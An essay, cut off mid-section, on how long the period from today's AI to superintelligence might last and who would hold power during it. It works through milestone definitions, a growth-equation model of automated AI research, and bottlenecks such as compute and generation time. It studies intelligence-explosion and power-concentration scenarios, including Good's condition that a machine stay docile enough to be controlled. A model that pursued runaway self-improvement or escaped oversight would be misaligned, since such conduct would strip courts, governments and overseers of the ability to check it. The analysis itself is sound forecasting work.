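# The period between today's AI and superintelligence: how long it could last and who would hold power in it

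## The milestones between today's AI and superintelligence

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task, from proving theorems to planning a company's next decade. No such system exists as of December 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI already writes most of the code inside the companies that build it. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow at some point. Two questions about the time in between are how long it will last and who will control the most capable systems during it. People who argue about its length often misunderstand each other because they count from different events.

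### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Irving John Good (1965), describes how AI could build its own successors. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

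Good thought someone would probably build this machine before 2000, but no one did. Good's guess about its construction has held up better. Good expected "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading systems are very large artificial neural networks.

But Good's argument has two gaps as a guide to timing. First, it starts with a machine that already outperforms every human at every intellectual task, so it doesn't cover the years before that machine exists. Second, a machine that can design a better machine produces an explosion only if the improvements keep coming quickly, which depends on how fast new ideas get harder to find. AI now does much of the work of building its successors but still falls well short of Good's definition. Later writers have therefore divided the path to superintelligence into stages.

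### Four milestones

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published some of the most exact definitions of these stages. It mostly avoids the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) because people mean different things by it. Instead, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines each milestone with a thought experiment about what would happen if someone dropped the future AI into the world of December 2025, the time of writing.

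The earliest milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. An AI passes the test if the company's AI project would move as fast with the AI and no human coders as with the human coders and no AI, when the AI runs on 5% of the project's computing hardware. Because the test compares whole workforces, an automated coder could presumably still be worse than a good engineer at some kinds of programming, as long as it made up the difference elsewhere.

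Besides writing code, AI researchers have to choose a direction, decide which experiments get scarce compute, and interpret the results. Forecasters call this skill research taste. A superhuman AI researcher passes the coding test and also has enough research taste, using 1% of the company's compute, to match a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best. Once such a system exists, human researchers are obsolete in AI research, though they may still contribute in other fields.

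Top-expert-level AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some forecasters mean this by "AGI". In the thought experiment for this milestone, the AI has the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It qualifies if it could then fully automate 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI compute.

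For superintelligence the bar rises to a level of quality no human reaches. The gap between the AI and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The AI Futures Project spells out the arithmetic for a narrower case, an AI that is superintelligent at AI research. Imagine drawing endlessly many researchers from the population that produced the real ones, find the percentile *p* at which the AI would fall among them, and convert that percentile into standard deviations from the median, *s*, using the normal distribution. The AI qualifies when

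*s*(AI) − *s*(top human) = 2 × [*s*(top human) − *s*(median human)].

The AI has to be three times as far above the median as the top human. If the best researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, roughly one person in 740, the AI must be 9 standard deviations above it. On a normal curve, nobody would be expected to score that high, even among as many people as have ever lived.

The factor of two is arbitrary, and a different factor would give a different date. No one can run these tests, because that would require sending a future AI back to 2025. They are still useful because they let two people find out whether they disagree about what will happen or only about what a term means. The group models progress in AI research and then translates it into general ability, a step it describes as very rough, so the two later milestones are less well supported than the two earlier ones.

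Forecasts of these milestones depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the point when all human occupations become fully automatable. Because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

### Two meanings of "takeoff speed"

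Forecasters use "takeoff speed" for how quickly AI moves through the later part of this road, but they disagree about which part.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the period from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. After human level, Bostrom's next milestone is "crossover", beyond which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. Later a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilisation, and strong superintelligence comes after that. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. *Superintelligence 6* does not find his argument convincing, and considers one assumption especially controversial, namely that either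 crossover is close to human level or growth becomes explosive before crossover.

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the length of an earlier period. It starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough compute to run all the copies needed. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to labour, so AI at the 20% threshold could add something like $10 trillion a year.

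Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". A single success such as automated driving might be enough to reach 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Davidson also concedes that the measure has other problems, since the share of tasks that AI can do is hard to observe and the economy keeps creating new tasks. He chose an early starting point because he thinks the larger disagreement is about how long it will take to get from AI that is hugely useful but still below human level to AI that can do everything a human professional can.

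The period Davidson measures ends roughly where Bostrom's begins, so someone can consistently expect a slow takeoff in one sense and a fast one in the other. Davidson's best guesses in 2023 were a median of three years from 20% to 100%, then less than one year from there to superintelligence. The three-year figure depends on which tasks count. For tasks in software and hardware research alone, the median guess was five years, because AI would probably reach 20% in research well before it did in the economy as a whole.

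The AI Futures Project measures from yet another milestone, the automated coder. A forecast that superintelligence will follow one year after that milestone could put it two years from today or twenty, depending on when the automated coder arrives. To use any of these forecasts to estimate the length of the period that begins with the AI of December 2026, a reader has to add the time left until the forecast's starting milestone, or subtract the time since it was reached.

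### How uneven AI is in late 2026

It is hard to tell where today's AI stands among these milestones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts state it, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

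Alpöge and Claude did different parts of the work. According to the Hindustan Times report *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 proved an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's argument uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Alpöge also admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out.

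*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a score of 41.3% for that model. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

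That is a sixteenfold rise in about a year. It also means that one of the strongest models on the market still falls short of a professional on more than half of these projects, in the same month that AI helped settle one of the most famous questions in mathematics. The two results are not a clean comparison. A specialist guided Claude through much of the proof, and Lean could confirm every step, whereas a freelance client judges the finished product and no program can certify that a design or a video is good. Still, neither figure places today's AI neatly on the list of milestones. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is beyond any expert's record, yet the test for top-expert-level AI is 95% of remote jobs, and 41.3% of freelance projects is some distance from that. (A job is also more than a series of separate projects, so the real distance may be larger.)

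### Why the period has no single start

The transition may be easier to understand one field at a time. At first, people clearly outperform AI. The next stage is what some writers on AI strategy call a "cyborg period", when people and AI have different strengths and a team of both beats either alone. In some fields, AI later becomes so much better that human help adds nothing or does harm. Chess and go have gone through all three stages. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to belong to the middle stage, perhaps late in it, given Alpöge's account of the last part of the work.

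Each field can thus have two turning points, which may come at different times. Some fields may skip the middle stage or never leave it. AI research could plausibly reach them early. Chan and colleagues point out that the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and that AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. Leading an organisation through years of unclear goals and shifting alliances has few of these features.

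The order in which AI reaches these milestones matters as much as the dates. If AI becomes very good at helping people negotiate and verify agreements before it takes over AI research, governments and companies will be better able to coordinate when research speeds up. Otherwise, they will have to rely on the institutions they have now. If AI becomes very good at persuasion or hacking early on, one group could use it to gain power over others long before AI is superhuman in general.

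A weakness of the scheme is that the fields affect one another. AI that surpasses people at research could soon produce AI that surpasses them at persuasion or military planning, and the separate transitions would then happen close together. Specialists also tend to see the decisive moment in their own field, whether research, warfare or politics. But if the transitions do happen at different times, no capability marks the start of the period for everyone, which is a good reason to count from a calendar date.

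### Why length and power belong together

Laws, court cases and treaties take months or years. If AI improves at its present pace, or somewhat faster, legislators can watch what a new system does, argue about it and respond before the next big change. An intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less, would remove most of that time. Chan and colleagues expect such an explosion to outpace normal policymaking and conclude that governments would need to prepare measures in advance. They add that companies use their new AI research systems internally first, so outsiders might not notice how far automation had gone.

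If the period is short, whoever had the best systems at the start would make most of the important choices. The leaders of a company, or officials with authority over it, would decide what to build next, who could use it and whether to slow down. Courts, voters and rival firms would have little time to object. Chan and colleagues argue that such checks work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They also argue that power could stay dispersed if the capabilities spread to other actors, or if AI became superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it did so generally, which would give society more time.

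A longer period lets more people take part in these decisions but does not ensure that they are good. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence to take years at least, because businesses adopt technology slowly, researchers may still need breakthroughs, and new computing capacity takes time to build. States would have leverage during those years, since training such systems takes amounts of compute and electricity that are hard to hide. But legislators who barely understand the technology could also face mass white-collar unemployment and frightened rivals abroad. Leicht warns that a government acting hastily under those conditions might nationalise AI development on security grounds and entrench the concentration of power.

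## How AI that does AI research could shorten the period

Leicht expects the transition to last years, but that could prove wrong if AI takes over AI research. Each new system would then help build its successor, which might arrive sooner as a result. Whether the time between systems shrinks depends on whether the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

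### Round the loop

Suppose an AI company trains a system that can do a researcher's whole job. The company runs many copies of it on its own chips, and the copies look for better algorithms, code and training data. Some of their discoveries reduce the computing power each copy needs, so the same chips can run more copies. Others make the next system more capable, so each copy does better work. Either way, the company has a stronger research workforce to develop the system after that.

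Chan and colleagues concentrate on the software feedback loop because a company can use improved software almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years because it requires factories and data centres. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, which is the same kind of feedback, but people still did much of the design work, and faster chips didn't make them work faster. As AI takes over more research tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the process.

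The workforce could be enormous. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On one test of AI research skills, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If such a run is worth a researcher's working day, the hardware could support

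10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7 researchers,

or 20 million. A researcher-day might really take ten times as many tokens or a tenth as many, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

To reach 20 million, OpenAI would have to use all of that hardware for research, leaving none to serve customers. The estimate also assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. If it cost a hundred times more, the estimate would fall to 200,000, which is still far more than the number of people any AI company employs.

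This workforce would keep growing even if the company never bought another chip. According to Chan and colleagues, the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers in eight months to just over two years. Software improvements alone would take longer, because cheaper hardware explains part of the fall in price. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold.

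*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar comparison for the whole world. Total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. This difference hardly affects the total while AI does a small share of the world's research. Once AI does about as much as people do, the total starts to grow at close to the AI rate.

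### The growth equation

More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because people tend to make the easy discoveries first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also points out this gap in Good's argument.

Economists describe the problem with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. In the version that Chan and colleagues use for AI,

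d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, for example how little compute it needs to reach a given level of ability, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast that quality rises. *E* is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research staff of constant size can keep improving software by the same percentage every year. If it is higher, the staff has to grow to maintain that rate.

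Under full automation, AI supplies all the labour. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting *kA* in place of *E* gives

d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/*A*) × d*A*/d*t* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the "returns to research effort". If *r* is above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and the acceleration fades even though AI is doing all the research.

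Researchers can estimate *r* from history without knowing λ or β separately. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate, the extra labour must have just offset the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of software quality. Since *r* is λ divided by β, it equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

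### Estimates of *r*

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for three subfields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and took rates of software progress from earlier studies. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models.

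Chan and colleagues give wide 90% intervals. The interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which progress would fade.

Measuring research effort differently suggests less explosive growth. Ho and Whitfill also looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, when its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute is given two-thirds of the weight, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. This gives an *r* of roughly 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues use similar figures and get about 1.

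Both results count compute as part of research effort. In a software-driven explosion, the stock of chips stays roughly fixed and only the labour grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this could cut all their estimates of *r* by a factor of three, to below 1. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their equation for simplicity, so their conclusion that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion applies only if compute doesn't limit progress first.

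### Ten times faster in 17 months

To turn *r* into a timetable, Chan and colleagues average the results for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Since λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed for training. The second doubling takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth only about two weeks. Progress is ten times as fast as at the start after roughly 8.5 doublings. Rounding up to nine, the total time is

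4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The 17 months start when AI research is fully automated, which no company has yet achieved.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that theory puts λ at 1 or below because researchers who work at the same time duplicate effort and have to coordinate. Ho and Whitfill also call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is still about right, even though they have too little data to estimate each one separately.

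The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly, so the ratio alone can't give a date. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.4, almost the same as before, but the difference is now only 0.2. Each doubling therefore takes 87% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 31 months. Researchers can't use data on growth rates to distinguish between these two pairs of exponents.

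The starting pace also matters, because the length of each later doubling is proportional to the length of the first. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress ranging from about threefold a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to tenfold a year for the whole process. The table shows how long the tenfold speed-up would take under different assumptions, counting from full automation.

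| First doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (tenfold a year) | 14 months | 25 months |
| 4.5 months (Chan and colleagues) | 17 months | 31 months |
| 7.6 months (threefold a year) | 29 months | 53 months |

An *r* of about 1.4 is thus compatible with a wait of little more than a year or of more than four years.

These figures could also be too long. They start from the pace that companies achieve today with thousands of human researchers, and replacing them with millions of AIs would presumably speed up progress at once. The equation doesn't reliably predict by how much. With λ = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress 126 times as fast, and with λ = 1.4, about 16,000 times as fast. Neither number is credible, because experiments take time to run and some discoveries have to wait for others.

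Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, models progress as limited by either the number of researchers or the methods that let them work side by side, whichever is scarcer. Software that coordinates large teams of AI agents is one such method. If these methods improve as fast as the workforce grows, automating research leads to an explosion in progress, as in the standard model. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation would speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly these methods improve.

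### Why *r* could be too high or too low

Companies bought far more compute during the same years in which they hired more researchers, so an estimate of *r* may credit researchers with gains that required the extra chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger benefits when a developer trains with a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If compute stopped growing, *r* would probably be lower than history suggests.

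Paper counts may instead make the estimate of *r* too low, because they miss ideas from outside a subfield. Language models rely on several such ideas, including "residual connections", a way of wiring neural networks that owes much to computer vision. AI companies also borrow ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. If Ho and Whitfill could include this outside work, they would measure slower growth in effort for the same growth in software, and their estimate of *r* would rise. Most estimates also ignore improvements after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use tools, which is another reason *r* could be higher.

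The hardest problem is the difference between efficiency and capability. The step *E* = *kA* works if better software simply lets a company run more copies of the same AI. But AI also gets smarter, and nobody knows how many average researchers it takes to replace one brilliant one, or whether any number would be enough. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, an early language model, would arguably have had little impact on the world.

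Ord therefore says the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter and would presumably do so whenever that was the better option. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the true *r* is higher. Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so an estimate that measured progress by intelligence could come out lower. Another problem is that the existing estimates measure how efficiently a company can train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently the company can run one.

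### Before full automation

The loop already operates while people do part of the research, but more weakly. Cunningham and colleagues find that it can accelerate progress without more staff or chips only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, which they put at about 1; how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable; and how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves.

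The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score of AI capability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. Each additional point would have to raise research effort by more than 15%, but since early 2025 the increase per point appears to have been about 9% at most. The 9% estimate is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them four times as productive, which is probably an overestimate.

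So the loop doesn't yet seem strong enough to sustain itself. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the current figure may be higher. In a note for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham say the effect of better models on the speed of algorithmic progress is the least certain part of the calculation, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

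### From a faster pace to superintelligence

Even a tenfold pace wouldn't mean that superintelligence had arrived. In Chan and colleagues' example, software is about 360 times better when the pace reaches tenfold. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a millionfold gain. Drawing on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, they suggest that it might turn 30,000 top-expert-level AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent researchers thinking 120 times as fast. Each of these would lead the best human expert by about three times the gap between the best expert and a median one. The AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence requires a lead of about twice that gap.

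A millionfold gain takes about 20 doublings, so a company that had reached the tenfold pace would have completed fewer than half of them. If the equation still held, the remaining doublings would take less than two months in total, because each would be much shorter than the last, and software quality would become infinite a few days later.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something has to slow progress first, whether a physical limit on software or the time each round of improvement takes. Nobody knows how far away the limit is. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, software must improve 100,000-fold before progress is ten times as fast, so it might reach the limit first. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than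 one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

Faster AI research might also not speed up other fields as much. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve very rapidly at tasks a computer can check, such as making algorithms more efficient, but slowly at work that requires judgement or has little data to learn from. The loop of AI improving AI would continue, because it needs only the abilities that help with AI research, whereas superintelligence requires much more. However, an AI working on a narrow goal could happen to find a method that lets models learn new skills from very little data, and progress in other fields might then catch up quickly.

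## What could make the period longer

Progress can't keep accelerating forever, so the length of the period depends on what slows progress first and how soon. Companies or governments could agree to slow down. But several constraints would apply even if everyone wanted to go as fast as possible, starting with the time it takes to build each new system.

### How long each round takes

A company's AI workforce improves in rounds, getting better only when the company has trained a new system and put it to work. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time and argues that it largely determines what kind of intelligence explosion is possible. The growth equation leaves out this delay because it assumes that every small gain immediately helps to produce the next one.

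Suppose the first round takes 3 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The total is

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 months.

Infinitely many rounds of improvement can fit into half a year if they shorten fast enough. If each adds the same amount to the AI's capability, capability passes every finite level before the six months are over. If every round takes 3 months instead, only two fit into six months and eight into two years. Capability would still be finite after those eight rounds, even if each brought an enormous gain.

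Ord proves that a graph of capability over time has a vertical asymptote, a date before which it rises past every level, only if capability has no ceiling and the rounds shrink so quickly that their total length is finite. If the *n*th round takes 1/*n* months, the total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote however large the gains are. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, the total is finite, and even gains that shrink as 1/*n* are enough to produce an asymptote.

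Growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote when improvement is continuous. Ord's example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

where *A* is capability. The percentage growth rate is log *A*, so it rises as the AI improves. The solution is a double exponential, *A*(*t*) = *A*₀^(e^*t*), where *A*₀ is the starting level. If *A* starts at 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10^20 after three, but it is finite at every date. Growth like this could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the total rose, because they learned from one another.

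Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, whereas other researchers use it for the ratio λ/β. In the growth equation, progress accelerates when either is above 1, but their values can differ. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. With Chan and colleagues' values, both are about 1.39, which makes them easy to confuse.

Generation times vary widely. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord thinks the shortest loops would soon stop producing gains, because they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Ord therefore expects generation times to stop shrinking at some point. Progress would accelerate while AI replaced human work, then continue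 exponentially at machine speed, faster than before, and eventually level off.

A minimum generation time doesn't necessarily make the period long. If rounds stopped shrinking at one week and each improved software by 10%, software would still get about 140 times better in a year, compared with three to ten times at recent rates. Ord also warns that simply running AI research at ten times its present speed would bring a decade of progress every year. So generation time adds much to the period only if the minimum is long.

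The time needed for training runs could make the period longer. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest runs now take three months or more. If every generation needed a new run of that length, there could be at most four generations a year, no matter how many AI researchers the company had. A company can work around this limit by continuing to improve one model after pretraining, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. It would also have a strong reason to choose shorter runs. At the tenfold pace, training efficiency would double about every two weeks, so a three-month run would finish with methods at least six doublings out of date. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much such workarounds can help.

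### Limits on working in parallel

Adding chips doesn't shorten a training run in proportion, because some calculations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Trammell calls this serial depth. More chips let a company run more experiments at the same time, but each experiment gets faster only with better technology, such as faster chips.

The same problem arises outside computing. Trammell imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install and test them, and then probably repeat the process several times. A good enough simulator of the production line would allow many tests at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

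Difficulty coordinating AI researchers could also slow progress. A million AI researchers are useful only if they try different things, learn from one another's results and combine their work. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

AI researchers also have advantages over people here. New copies don't need years of education because they start with everything the model knows, and they can share code and experiment logs. Companies may eventually be able to make the copies' thinking more varied than that of a human team of the same size. Trammell accepts that switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work at once. But if the workforce kept growing, it could exceed the new limit too, unless coordination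 methods kept improving.

Trammell still thinks that automating research would probably lead to an explosion, and he mainly questions forecasts of when it would happen. Researchers could measure the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same amount of time, then seeing at what size extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this on a large scale, timetables that simply multiply the number of researchers are probably too short.

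### Compute for experiments

If a growing AI workforce has to test its ideas on a fixed stock of chips, it could be left waiting for computer time. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research group Forethought calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If research compute *K* and labour *L* matter equally, a standard formula for research effort is

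*F* = [½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The effect of extra labour on AI research depends heavily on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and the other input. If both inputs start at 1 and labour grows a thousandfold, research effort rises 266-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that compute can substitute for labour.

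On this reading of the data, σ is about 2.6, so labour and compute replace each other easily. But frontier models also grew much larger, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.1. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

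The likelihood of a software-driven explosion therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion requires ideas to get easier to discover as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to discover, a constant number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which they consider implausible.

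Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how companies divide their compute, so they assumed that research always used a third as much as training, a ratio that one news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

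The usual reply is that small experiments can stand in for large ones. If a company can extrapolate reliably from tests a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. Chan and colleagues note that developers already extrapolate successfully from very small models. But a fixed thousandfold advantage would raise the limit on research effort without removing it. To keep progress accelerating, AI would have to get steadily better at extrapolating, or find ideas that need little testing. More efficient algorithms aren't enough by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion.

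Cunningham and colleagues treat compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models as separate inputs, any of which could become scarce. A company with a fixed number of chips can't run more AI researchers without taking chips away from other uses. If compute turns out to be the bottleneck, the length of the period will depend mostly on how fast companies can build data centres.

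### Data and hard-to-automate tasks

Language models learned most of what they know from text on the internet. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of this text is on course to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress beyond 2028. People can write new examples for AI to learn from, but they may struggle to do so once the AI is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this problem by letting models attempt a task many times and learn from the attempts that succeed. The same method suits much of AI research, since an AI can change a training program and measure whether it runs better. Biology is harder because cell cultures and clinical trials give slow, noisy and expensive feedback. A shortage of data would therefore probably delay superintelligence more than it would slow AI research.

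Some parts of AI research may also resist automation. If every project needs people for 5% of the work, moving all the human researchers onto that 5% lets research go at most 20 times as fast. If the share falls to 1%, the limit is 100 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore separates two effects of better technology: it lets a given amount of compute do more AI research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. When a project needs all its tasks, cheaper AI labour soon stops helping unless the human share keeps shrinking as well. (*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out compute limits, so its model covers only the replacement of human labour.)

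The size of this effect will differ between fields. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that it depends on how many research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. An AI that is excellent at designing cancer drugs may speed up cancer research only modestly if most of the delay comes from testing them on patients.

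The evidence on how soon AI research could be automated is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only in broad outline, up from 1% in March. But GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days. The last few per cent of the work could take much longer to automate than the first half.

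In a theoretical reply, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that bottlenecks, such as a few tasks that are hard to automate, don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The paper doesn't show that automation will advance that fast, and Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will remain difficult.

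### Chips, factories and robots

If software progress faded before superintelligence, AI could still speed up its own development through hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that are slower than the software loop. In one, AI improves chip technology so that each new chip does more calculations. In the other, AI and robots build more chips, which means automating factories and eventually the industries that supply them.

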